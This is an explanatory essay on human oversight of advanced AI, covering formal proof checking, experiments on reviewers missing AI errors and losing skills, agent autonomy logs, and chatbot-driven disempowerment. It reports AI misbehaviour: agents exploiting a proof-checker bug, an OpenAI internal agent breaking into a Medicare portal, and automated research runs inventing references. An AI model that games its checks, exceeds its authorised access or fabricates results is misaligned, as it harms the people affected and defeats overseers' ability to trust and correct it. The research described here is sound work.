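On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It was 17 million lines long. A reviewer reading 2,400 lines a day, as in the earlier software firm example, would have needed about 7,000 days to read it.

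Mathematicians confirmed it in one. Alpöge had released the proof in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that a formal proof goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, so a computer can check every step. The part of Lean that does this, its *kernel*, only checks that each step follows the rules, which requires no insight into prime numbers. According to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, one independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

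This seriously challenges the idea that overseers must fall behind. The checker is far less capable than Claude in every other respect, yet it can reject any invalid step Claude writes. A system cannot get a mistake past the checker with a cleverer argument. Mathematicians also knew the hypothesis was true, and could rely on it, before they could fully explain why. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page draft guide published two days after the release, still depended on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

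### What the checker guarantees

A sound checker guarantees that a precise statement follows from a short list of axioms, but people still have to check that the statement means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so the statement fails when a, b and c are all zero. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, although it would reject any supposed proof.

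This part of the check was fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis. The statement was already in Mathlib, a mathematical library that experts had carefully reviewed, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's proof was of that exact statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also reports that dozens of people compiled the code successfully.

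Other statements are much harder to read. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry in mathematics. According to the Xena blog, about 5,600 lines of definitions are essential to the theorem's statement, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the most important ones. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 came with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code lacked even a statement of the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that the code included one, but a reader who saw only that the paper had "Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

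The checker could also be wrong. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers that year, and that some people worried an AI might exploit one instead of finding a real proof. He had not seen an AI do this in Lean without being told to try, although agents in the simulated mathematics conference that Genewein and colleagues describe did exploit a bug in their own checker. Breitner built a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can never accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is consistent. The Riemann proof passed con-leche and several other independently written checkers.

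Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose AI found the proof. This matters less than it would in a debate or a code review, because anyone can rerun the same checkers without AI.

### Why most goals have no such checker

AI has made formal proofs much faster to write. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took roughly 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The same methods could extend to software, since a property such as "this program never sends the password to another computer" can be stated precisely in mathematics. That would make it easier to guarantee how bounded systems behave and to check some of the code that people no longer have time to read.

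But someone has to write the statement to be proved. A software firm could ask for proof that its pricing system never sells below cost, but it probably couldn't write down everything it wants from its prices, such as customers finding them fair. A city that asks for a better transport plan has the same problem, and its residents may not know what they object to until the buses start running. A proof also applies to the world only as far as its assumptions do. Engineers can prove that a bridge design will carry a certain load if the steel has a certain strength, but they have to test the steel to find out whether it does.

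In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) treat formal proof as the purest case of trustworthy checking and ask what takes its place in other kinds of research. They examined 24 AI research systems in detail. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but they had released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

Physical experiments offer a partial substitute for proof, though people can misread them. A robotic laboratory called A-Lab was reported to have made dozens of inorganic compounds, but outside scientists later questioned whether the compounds had been identified correctly. An evaluation by another AI can be an even weaker check. GPT-4 helped produce the results of ChemCrow, an AI chemistry assistant, but when asked to evaluate them, it could not reliably tell the sound ones from the flawed ones. For many tasks now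 given to AI, the final check is therefore still human judgment, which has its own weaknesses.

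## Experiments on people checking AI work

People who supervise a machine get less practice at its job as the machine gets better at it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants, where automatic controls did the routine work and operators watched them and stepped in when something went wrong. Experienced operators can move a process to a new setting with very few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot it in one direction and then the other. Bainbridge pointed out that such skills deteriorate without use, so operators who mostly watch lose the skills they need to step in.

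The more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in. The operator is also left with the rare and difficult cases that the machine could not handle, so operators of automated plants need more training than before. AI adds a further difficulty, because many plant operators in 1983 had at least run the process by hand, whereas a programmer who starts work today may never have written much code alone.

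### Automation bias and approval fatigue

People who still have the skill to check AI work may not use it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. A doctor might overlook a tumour because the software did not mark it, or accept its diagnosis when the scan plainly contradicts it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites research that found both kinds of mistake among experts as well as novices, and found that training and instructions did not prevent them.

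An agent that asks permission before each risky step may send its user dozens of requests in an afternoon, nearly all of them harmless. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how users then stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem called *approval fatigue*. This can happen even to someone who doesn't particularly trust the agent.

Reviewers can miss errors because they are tired, because they defer to the AI, or because they have lost the skill to recognize a mistake. Researchers can't identify the cause by counting missed errors alone. A tired reviewer may need a break and a deferential one may need a reason to doubt the AI's work, but neither would help a reviewer who doesn't know the subject well enough to spot the mistake.

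### Programmers and hidden defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on people overseeing a coding agent. Thirty-six programmers each worked on six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In every round, the agent produced correct code for one task, code with a hidden defect for another, and code that visibly failed for the third. The code with hidden defects passed the automatic checks supplied with the task, while the visibly failing code did not, and a comment explained what was wrong with it. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own tests and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the automatic checks covered only basic functions.

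Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43 (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

They had rarely skipped checking altogether. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this. Neither would a test with a cancelled charge, though that at least examines something the task asked for. A charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it at once, because the balance should come to zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each participant got:

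| Step reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did any checking beyond the required automatic check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test. The biggest drop was between checking at all and checking something relevant, so a manager who only confirmed that the programmers had run tests would have learned very little. In many of the irrelevant checks, participants asked the agent to review its own work.

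People with more programming skill fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which gives some reason to doubt that people will become good overseers simply by using agents a lot.

Visible failures seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. When a hidden defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9%). A single success may have restored their trust. But those 11 tasks came from six people, and across the whole experiment participants did about equally well on hidden defects before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%). The drop is worth testing again with more people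 before basing policy on it.

Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing their first-round results, but their confidence hardly changed. They did not check more often in the second round, but they better understood what their checks revealed. The improvement may have come from feedback, practice or suspicion, since one participant said the results had made them wonder whether the tasks contained a trap. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because everyone received the feedback.

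The 39% average also depends on which defects the researchers planted, because success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on the billing task. Low stakes may have made participants careless. But the agent was wrong in four of the six tasks, more often than any company would tolerate in a product, and such frequent errors should have kept people alert. Reviewers who see one serious mistake a month may well do worse.

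### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

Programmers can at least run the code they are checking, but Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who had to judge an AI's answers on subjects they knew little about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs, in this case the belief that the AI was probably right. The researchers had told participants that it was right most of the time, but not always.

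In the first study, 192 people answered four questions, each with two possible answers. They guessed, discussed the question with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%. The model's initial answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by copying them. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

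People in the first study had only about seven minutes per question and could not look anything up. In the second study, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers each check GPT-4's answers to 48 questions over several weeks, and paid them to spend about 20 minutes researching each answer online without AI. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to test its answer.

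Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time, so participants did no better than if they had accepted every answer. After doing the research, they also became more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Extra pay for correct answers, introduced for the second batch of participants, did not remove this effect. A long answer contains many claims, and someone who confirms several of them may feel reassured about a conclusion that depends on a different one.

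A separate group of ten people scored 73% without seeing an AI answer. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main study. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result gives some support to having reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's.

An experiment from 2022 had looked more hopeful, because people working with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the success could have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't. A review of 106 experiments, which they also cite, fits that explanation. Teams of people and AI usually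 did better than either alone when the person was the stronger partner, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, which is the situation a widening capability gap produces.

The studies used models from 2023 and questions chosen to be hard for laypeople. A lawyer would presumably have judged the contract questions better. The results are most informative about overseers who lack the expertise to find the error themselves, and experts would be in a similar position if AI systems surpassed them.

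### Learning with an assistant

If checking work well depends on knowing how to do it, it matters whether people still learn the work when AI does it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme included the research.

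The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill most useful for checking an agent's code. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to work out the causes themselves. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some participants spent many minutes writing questions to the AI.

Speed and quiz scores varied with how people used the assistant. The four who left all the coding to it finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven people who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%, close to the group without AI. Four others, who repeatedly asked the assistant to find and fix errors, took the longest (31 minutes) and scored the lowest (24%). Participants chose these approaches themselves, so the differences may partly reflect how keen they were to learn. In an early trial run of Shen and Tamkin's experiment,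 35% of the group without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so after clearer warnings.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether using AI makes people worse at something they can already do. Participants solved fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others, and skipped more problems.

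In the first version of the test, the researchers excluded people who could not solve enough of the early problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying answers. With a fair entry test and 585 people in the analysis, the AI group scored 71% and the other group 77%. The difference shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The loss was concentrated among people who had asked the AI for answers, who scored 65%, while those who asked for hints scored 76%. Since the experiment lasted only about 15 minutes, the loss may reflect annoyance or a missing warm-up more than any lasting loss of ability.

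Other experiments suggest the opposite. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews one by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised later scores without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It came mainly from people who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access to it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that assistants designed to withhold answers and guide the user instead have prevented losses, but have not yet produced better results than working without AI.

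So AI help does not necessarily weaken the skills needed to check AI work. The effect depends on whether the person still does the thinking. In the Python experiment, full delegation to AI was the fastest approach and one of the worst for learning. The competitive pressure behind the argument for gradual loss of control could therefore weaken these skills, since firms that reward speed would encourage full delegation.

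Pocket calculators are the usual counter-example, since they did not destroy mathematical understanding, despite many people's fears. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, gives two reasons. Students learned the basics before they used calculators, and calculators could do only the arithmetic, so students still had to set up the problem and judge the result. AI can attempt those parts too. It can also be wrong in fluent prose that a novice cannot fault, whereas a calculator is reliable at the few things it does. Schools can still control whether students learn the basics before they use AI.

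### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues conclude from findings like these that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users who cannot keep up with an agent's output and have a job to get done take shortcuts, such as assuming that code works if it passes its tests. Over time they lose the habit of checking closely and the knowledge they need to do it.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends it to. Those outputs will then make the next overseer even less careful. The loop resembles Christiano's first route to failure, with approval as the easily measured stand-in for good work. Mitchell and colleagues have no experiment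 that shows the full loop.

The slogan is also stronger than the experiments justify. Most of them involve people who use AI to produce something, and far fewer involve people whose main job is to check AI work. Participants improved in the one experiment described above that repeated the checking. They may have improved because they learned within the hour which defects they had missed, whereas a reviewer at a software firm may never find out, or may hear from a customer a year later.

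One proposed remedy would supply that feedback by having firms plant known errors, called canaries, in an agent's output and check whether reviewers catch them. If a reviewer catches 8 of 20, her estimated detection rate is 40%, but with so few canaries the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. The firm would still learn far more about her detection rate from canaries than from how confident she is, but it would need many more of them to notice a modest decline, and they would have to resemble the mistakes the agent really makes.

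Mitchell and colleagues suggest other measures. Some add deliberate friction, such as having reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's, or requiring a specific check before a consequential step. Others save reviewers' attention, such as having software verify whatever needs no judgement, or letting an agent submit a finished logical unit of work for review instead of asking about every command. Employers can schedule breaks, rotate staff, have them regularly do the underlying job without AI, choose reviewers who gain nothing from approving the work, and drop output targets that discourage careful reading. Friction tends to be unpopular with users, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring how long reviewers spend on each decision is a form of workplace surveillance.

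Some people expect overseers to adapt without these remedies, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that users have to follow an agent's actions as they happen, rather than evaluate a page of results, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Others expect better explanations from the AI to solve the problem. Explanations can help, but they can also make people more trusting even when they are wrong. In the confirmation-bias study, the AI's list of research questions was a sensible way to support human judgement, but it didn't help, perhaps because experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead to anything useful. Most of the remedies for agents still need a similar test.

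### A trial of human checkpoints

One substantial trial of a redesigned workflow did produce much better results. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had AI agents carry out social-science studies from the research question to the finished paper, using data ranging from British health records to population registers from Qing-dynasty China. In 100 of the 280 runs, AI did everything. In another 100, ordinary fixed code prepared the data and did the statistics, and a human researcher had to approve the question, the method and publication. The researcher approved the question and method before seeing the results, so attractive findings could not influence those choices.

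Three experts who did not know which process had produced each study found critical failures in 72% of the fully automated runs and 16% of the runs with the new process. Fabrications such as invented references were the main failure in 21 of the automated runs and in 3 of the runs with the new process.

This is good evidence for the whole package, but the package contained more than human oversight. A further 80 runs separated the two changes:

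| | With human checkpoints | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data and statistics | 20% failed | 35% failed |
| AI-written code | 45% failed | 70% failed |

Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so the difference in the first row is 4 failures against 7, which chance could easily produce. Across both rows, there were 13 failures in 40 runs with checkpoints and 21 in 40 without. People probably helped, but by less than the drop from 72% to 16% suggests.

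Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if the researcher spotted a serious flaw and refused to publish. This is reasonable because a checkpoint is meant to stop bad work, but it also means that a researcher who rejected everything would have a failure rate of zero. This scoring probably also explains why only 16% of the runs with the full process counted as failures, even though 35% fell short on the reasoning from data to cause.

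In one run, the AI tried to estimate whether a Chinese health-insurance scheme had reduced inflammation in rural people by comparing them with city dwellers. A standard test, run by the fixed code, showed that the two groups had already been diverging before the scheme began, which invalidated the comparison. The AI reviewers at first played this down. Later rounds of review gave it more weight, and the human researcher finally refused to publish.

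That researcher had advantages over the programmers who faced hidden defects. The researcher had only three decisions to make, rather than hundreds, and a reliable test had already produced the decisive evidence. The trial suggests that people can oversee AI well under such conditions. It did not measure how long the researchers spent on each decision or whether others would have decided differently, so it cannot show how well the checkpoints would work when the same person had already reviewed dozens of studies that month.

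### From an hour in the laboratory to a career

The main weakness of all these experiments is how little time they cover. The session in the Python learning study took about an hour on average, and the fraction problems took about 15 minutes. The freelancers worked for weeks, but they were answering quiz questions outside their own profession. Professionals know their systems, have colleagues to ask and may lose their jobs over a bad mistake, which could make them better overseers than the volunteers. But they also have deadlines and may go months without seeing a serious error, which could make oversight harder.

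A short experiment cannot show whether someone who relies on AI for five years loses a skill, or how quickly they would regain it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) makes this point about the experiments on fractions and coding. It also describes a study lasting several weeks in which people's accuracy on new problems immediately after using AI declined from week to week. Evidence from workplaces is thin. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists one contested hospital study, the experience of aviation, and some small or correlational findings.

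In a simulator test of 126 airline pilots, which Gan and Gan cite, recent practice was a better predictor of how well pilots flew a manual approach than total flying experience was. Regulators already require recent practice in some jobs. American airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, and nuclear reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts every quarter to keep their active status.

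A firm that uses AI to check work has an incentive to let its staff fall out of practice at checking, and the incentive grows as the AI improves. Gan and Gan illustrate this with calculations, based on assumed costs rather than observations, for a firm that weighs the cost of training its staff against the cost of missed errors. With the weakest AI checker, staff stay in practice, and the firm catches 86.8% of errors in normal operation and 75% when the checker first breaks down. With the strongest, the firm stops routine practice, and it catches 99.3% of errors in normal operation but only 21.5% when the checker first breaks down. A firm could therefore weaken its human backup deliberately because doing so makes financial sense, even if no one becomes complacent.

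Retraining after the breakdown would come too late to prevent the first errors. If a team loses a tenth of its skill in each period and new training takes four periods to work, the team's initial skill goes through three rounds of loss before the training helps. The team must begin with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 times, the skill it needs. A firm that wanted the equivalent of ten capable reviewers throughout would have to keep nearly fourteen.

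Gan and Gan propose measuring how fast skill fades by following the same workers over time, recording how much of the job they still do themselves, and repeatedly testing them without the AI. Employers would have to set aside working hours for these tests, which add nothing to output as long as the AI keeps running.

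## Records of how people delegate to AI

People who have become used to AI at work occasionally have to work without it, which provides a rough version of the test that Gan and Gan propose. Records from these workplaces cover real professionals over months, but nobody controls what else changes during that time.

### Doctors who went back to working without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible adenomas on the screen. Four centres in Poland introduced such software at the end of 2021, and from then on the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared the three months before the introduction with the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors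 had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | Doctor found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

When the doctors worked without AI, the share of examinations in which they found adenomas was 6 percentage points lower than before (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. One explanation is that doctors had come to wait for the software's marks and searched less carefully when there were none.

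The workload also changed. The centres recorded 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, an increase of 74%, and hurried doctors may miss more. The two periods also involved different patients, and age and sex capture only part of their risk. Randomised trials have generally found that this kind of software helps doctors detect more adenomas, yet these doctors found fewer with it than before it arrived (third row of the table). That difference is small enough to be chance, but it may mean that something other than AI lowered detection throughout the second period.

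Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. A change in attention seems more likely than a loss of knowledge, and it might be easier to reverse. A comparison with centres that did not introduce AI during the same months would have helped separate these explanations. The study is still the most direct clinical evidence of deskilling, and a good reason to repeat the measurement elsewhere.

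### How programmers supervise a coding agent

Programmers leave a more detailed record than doctors do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks permission before each action unless the user switches to automatic approval, and users can interrupt it while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from millions of interactions to show how automatic approval and interruptions change as users gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that had risen to more than 40%.

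Experienced users also interrupted more often, stopping Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.) Anthropic concludes that people supervise differently as they gain experience, moving from checking each step in advance, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

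The logs support the claim that the kind of oversight changes, but they are much weaker evidence that the new kind works as well. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they had enough to continue alone. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they gave such context or corrections in about 3% of turns, and nobody knows how many mistakes they missed in the rest.

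Experience may not have caused the change either. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. They may also have given it harder tasks, which need more interruptions.

How much oversight is lost depends on how carefully users were reviewing requests before approving them. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that users approve 93% of permission requests. This rate alone doesn't establish whether users are rubber-stamping, because the share of requests that deserved refusal is unknown. If only 2% were bad, for example, a perfectly attentive user would approve 98%.

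One clear advantage of approval is that it comes before the action. Someone who watches and interrupts can restore a file the agent has damaged but cannot take back an email it has sent. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and Claude judged only 0.8% irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Requiring approval for irreversible actions and monitoring the rest would be a sensible compromise if software could reliably tell them apart in advance.

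People were also less involved in harder work. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes approving each one impractical, but reviewers are also most likely to face an understanding gap on these tasks.

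The agent compensates for some of this by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Most of these questions were about the work itself, such as which approach the user preferred. Asking helps when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but it doesn't prevent confident mistakes, and a user who relies on it is leaving part of the oversight to the agent.

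Fewer interventions can also mean that the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, so less intervention was probably reasonable. But programmers can check code by running it, and Anthropic acknowledges that the shift may be slower or look different in fields where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it.

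### Tools that read and tools that act

How closely people need to watch an agent depends on what it can do. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute examined 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein used an AI model to sort them into tools for perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) and action (changing something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending money).

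Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. Among tools from registered companies, they rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Packages that can make payments were still a small part of the total, but their number grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Downloads are only a rough measure of use. Developers publish tools in packages, and Stein counts each download of a package as one use of every tool in it. If a calendar package contains one tool that reads appointments and three that change them, 75% of its recorded use counts as action, even if the agent only reads. Only about a fifth of the packages had download figures, and many downloads probably come from developers trying things out. The data are therefore a more reliable record of what people equip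 agents to do than of what agents do. About two-thirds of the tools are for software and other IT work, and many of the actions are ordinary, such as saving a file.

Even so, the shift towards general-purpose tools weakens one of the main ways to limit a system, which is to restrict its tools. An airline that gives its agent only a refund tool knows what the agent can do with it. Permission to use a browser covers reading the news, buying a car and deleting an account, so a user who grants it has barely specified what the agent may do. Stein suggests that future permissions could depend on what the agent is using the tool for, and that large transfers could require a person to confirm their identity.

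AI also helps build these tools. The share of new packages with visible traces of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. People still decide whether to publish and install the packages, but human programming effort no longer limits how quickly agents gain new abilities to act.

### Handing over personal decisions

When people delegate to AI outside work, they often don't use an agent. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave their partner and follows its recommendation has delegated the decision, even though the chatbot can't act for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025.

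The researchers call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Losing a skill does not automatically count. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars can still go where she wants if she has satellite navigation. Someone's real values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it.

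A small AI model first removed conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, along with those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the others from "none" to "severe" for each type of distortion. A conversation has severe potential for reality distortion if, for example, the AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. For value judgements, the severe level means that the user systematically leaves moral questions to the AI, and for actions, that they hand over many decisions in different parts of life. To protect privacy, the researchers studied summaries of groups of similar conversations. Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked, published approximate rates:

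| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

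The severe rates are less certain than the large sample suggests. In validation tests, more than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that standard counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreeing. Small error rates also matter more for rare categories. If the AI wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of the roughly 1,140 conversations it flagged for severe reality distortion would be false positives. Sharma and colleagues found some clear misclassifications. For example, when looking for users who treated the AI as their master, the system also flagged users who made the AI call *them* "Master".

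Evidence of actual harm was rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and sometimes acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, they had acted on the AI's advice in ways that appeared to conflict with their values. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had written, and made comments such as "it wasn't me". These figures probably miss many cases, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice have little reason to go back and tell it.

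Users usually asked for this kind of help, such as a verdict on a partner or a complete script for a difficult conversation, and mostly accepted what they got. Relying on AI in this way is a small-scale example of passive loss of control.

### Trends and ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The share also rose within the most affected subjects, so a shift towards personal topics cannot fully explain the increase.

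The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was gradual, and people may also have become more comfortable discussing private problems. Alternatively, the only change may have been in who left ratings. When models make fewer basic errors, fewer people give a thumbs down for bad code, so emotional conversations make up more of the rated sample. The trend is therefore a reason to keep measuring, but only weak evidence that conversations in general became more disempowering.

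Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more positively than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or taken on values that weren't theirs, partly because some of those signs were expressions of regret. Users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly. This is broadly consistent with Oberman's assumption that people who defer to an adviser also approve of it more, although the study did not follow users over time.

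Training a model directly on such ratings could therefore encourage deference. Anthropic's actual training signal looked less harmful in a small test. The researchers generated several answers to each of 360 artificial prompts and selected among them with a preference model, which scores answers by how likely people are to prefer them. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not much change how often answers were disempowering.

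### The link to gradual disempowerment

Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who wrote the study with two other people, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study proposes how private conversations could lead to the loss of influence described in that paper. Before people compete with fully autonomous AI, they will compete with teams of people and AI. Suppose the people in those teams let the AI shape their judgements, so that their work no longer reflects their own values. If the teams are also faster or better, they will displace people who work alone. More and more economically and culturally important work would then be nominally done by people but express values that nobody really holds.

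This fills a gap in the argument for gradual loss of control by explaining how human influence might shrink while people still have their jobs. But the data don't test this explanation, because the study did not compare what teams and individuals produce or observe any competition between them. The rates were also highest in conversations about relationships, where people don't compete in a market, and lowest in software development, where they do. A programmer may lose influence in ways these categories don't cover, such as by accepting a design she does not understand, but showing this would require separate evidence.

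Sharma and colleagues recognise that the larger scenario is more permanent and structural than anything in their transcripts, and that it could happen whether or not people's judgement is distorted. A person could have accurate beliefs and act on her own values, yet have no say in an economy that no longer needs her. The study is best read as evidence that people sometimes give up judgement voluntarily and like the experience, which makes one step of the argument more plausible.

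### An agent's hour and a government's three months

Incident reports also show that people can be slow to notice what an agent has done. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

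| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in between about 4 and 5 a.m. | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security weakness | 88 |
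| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

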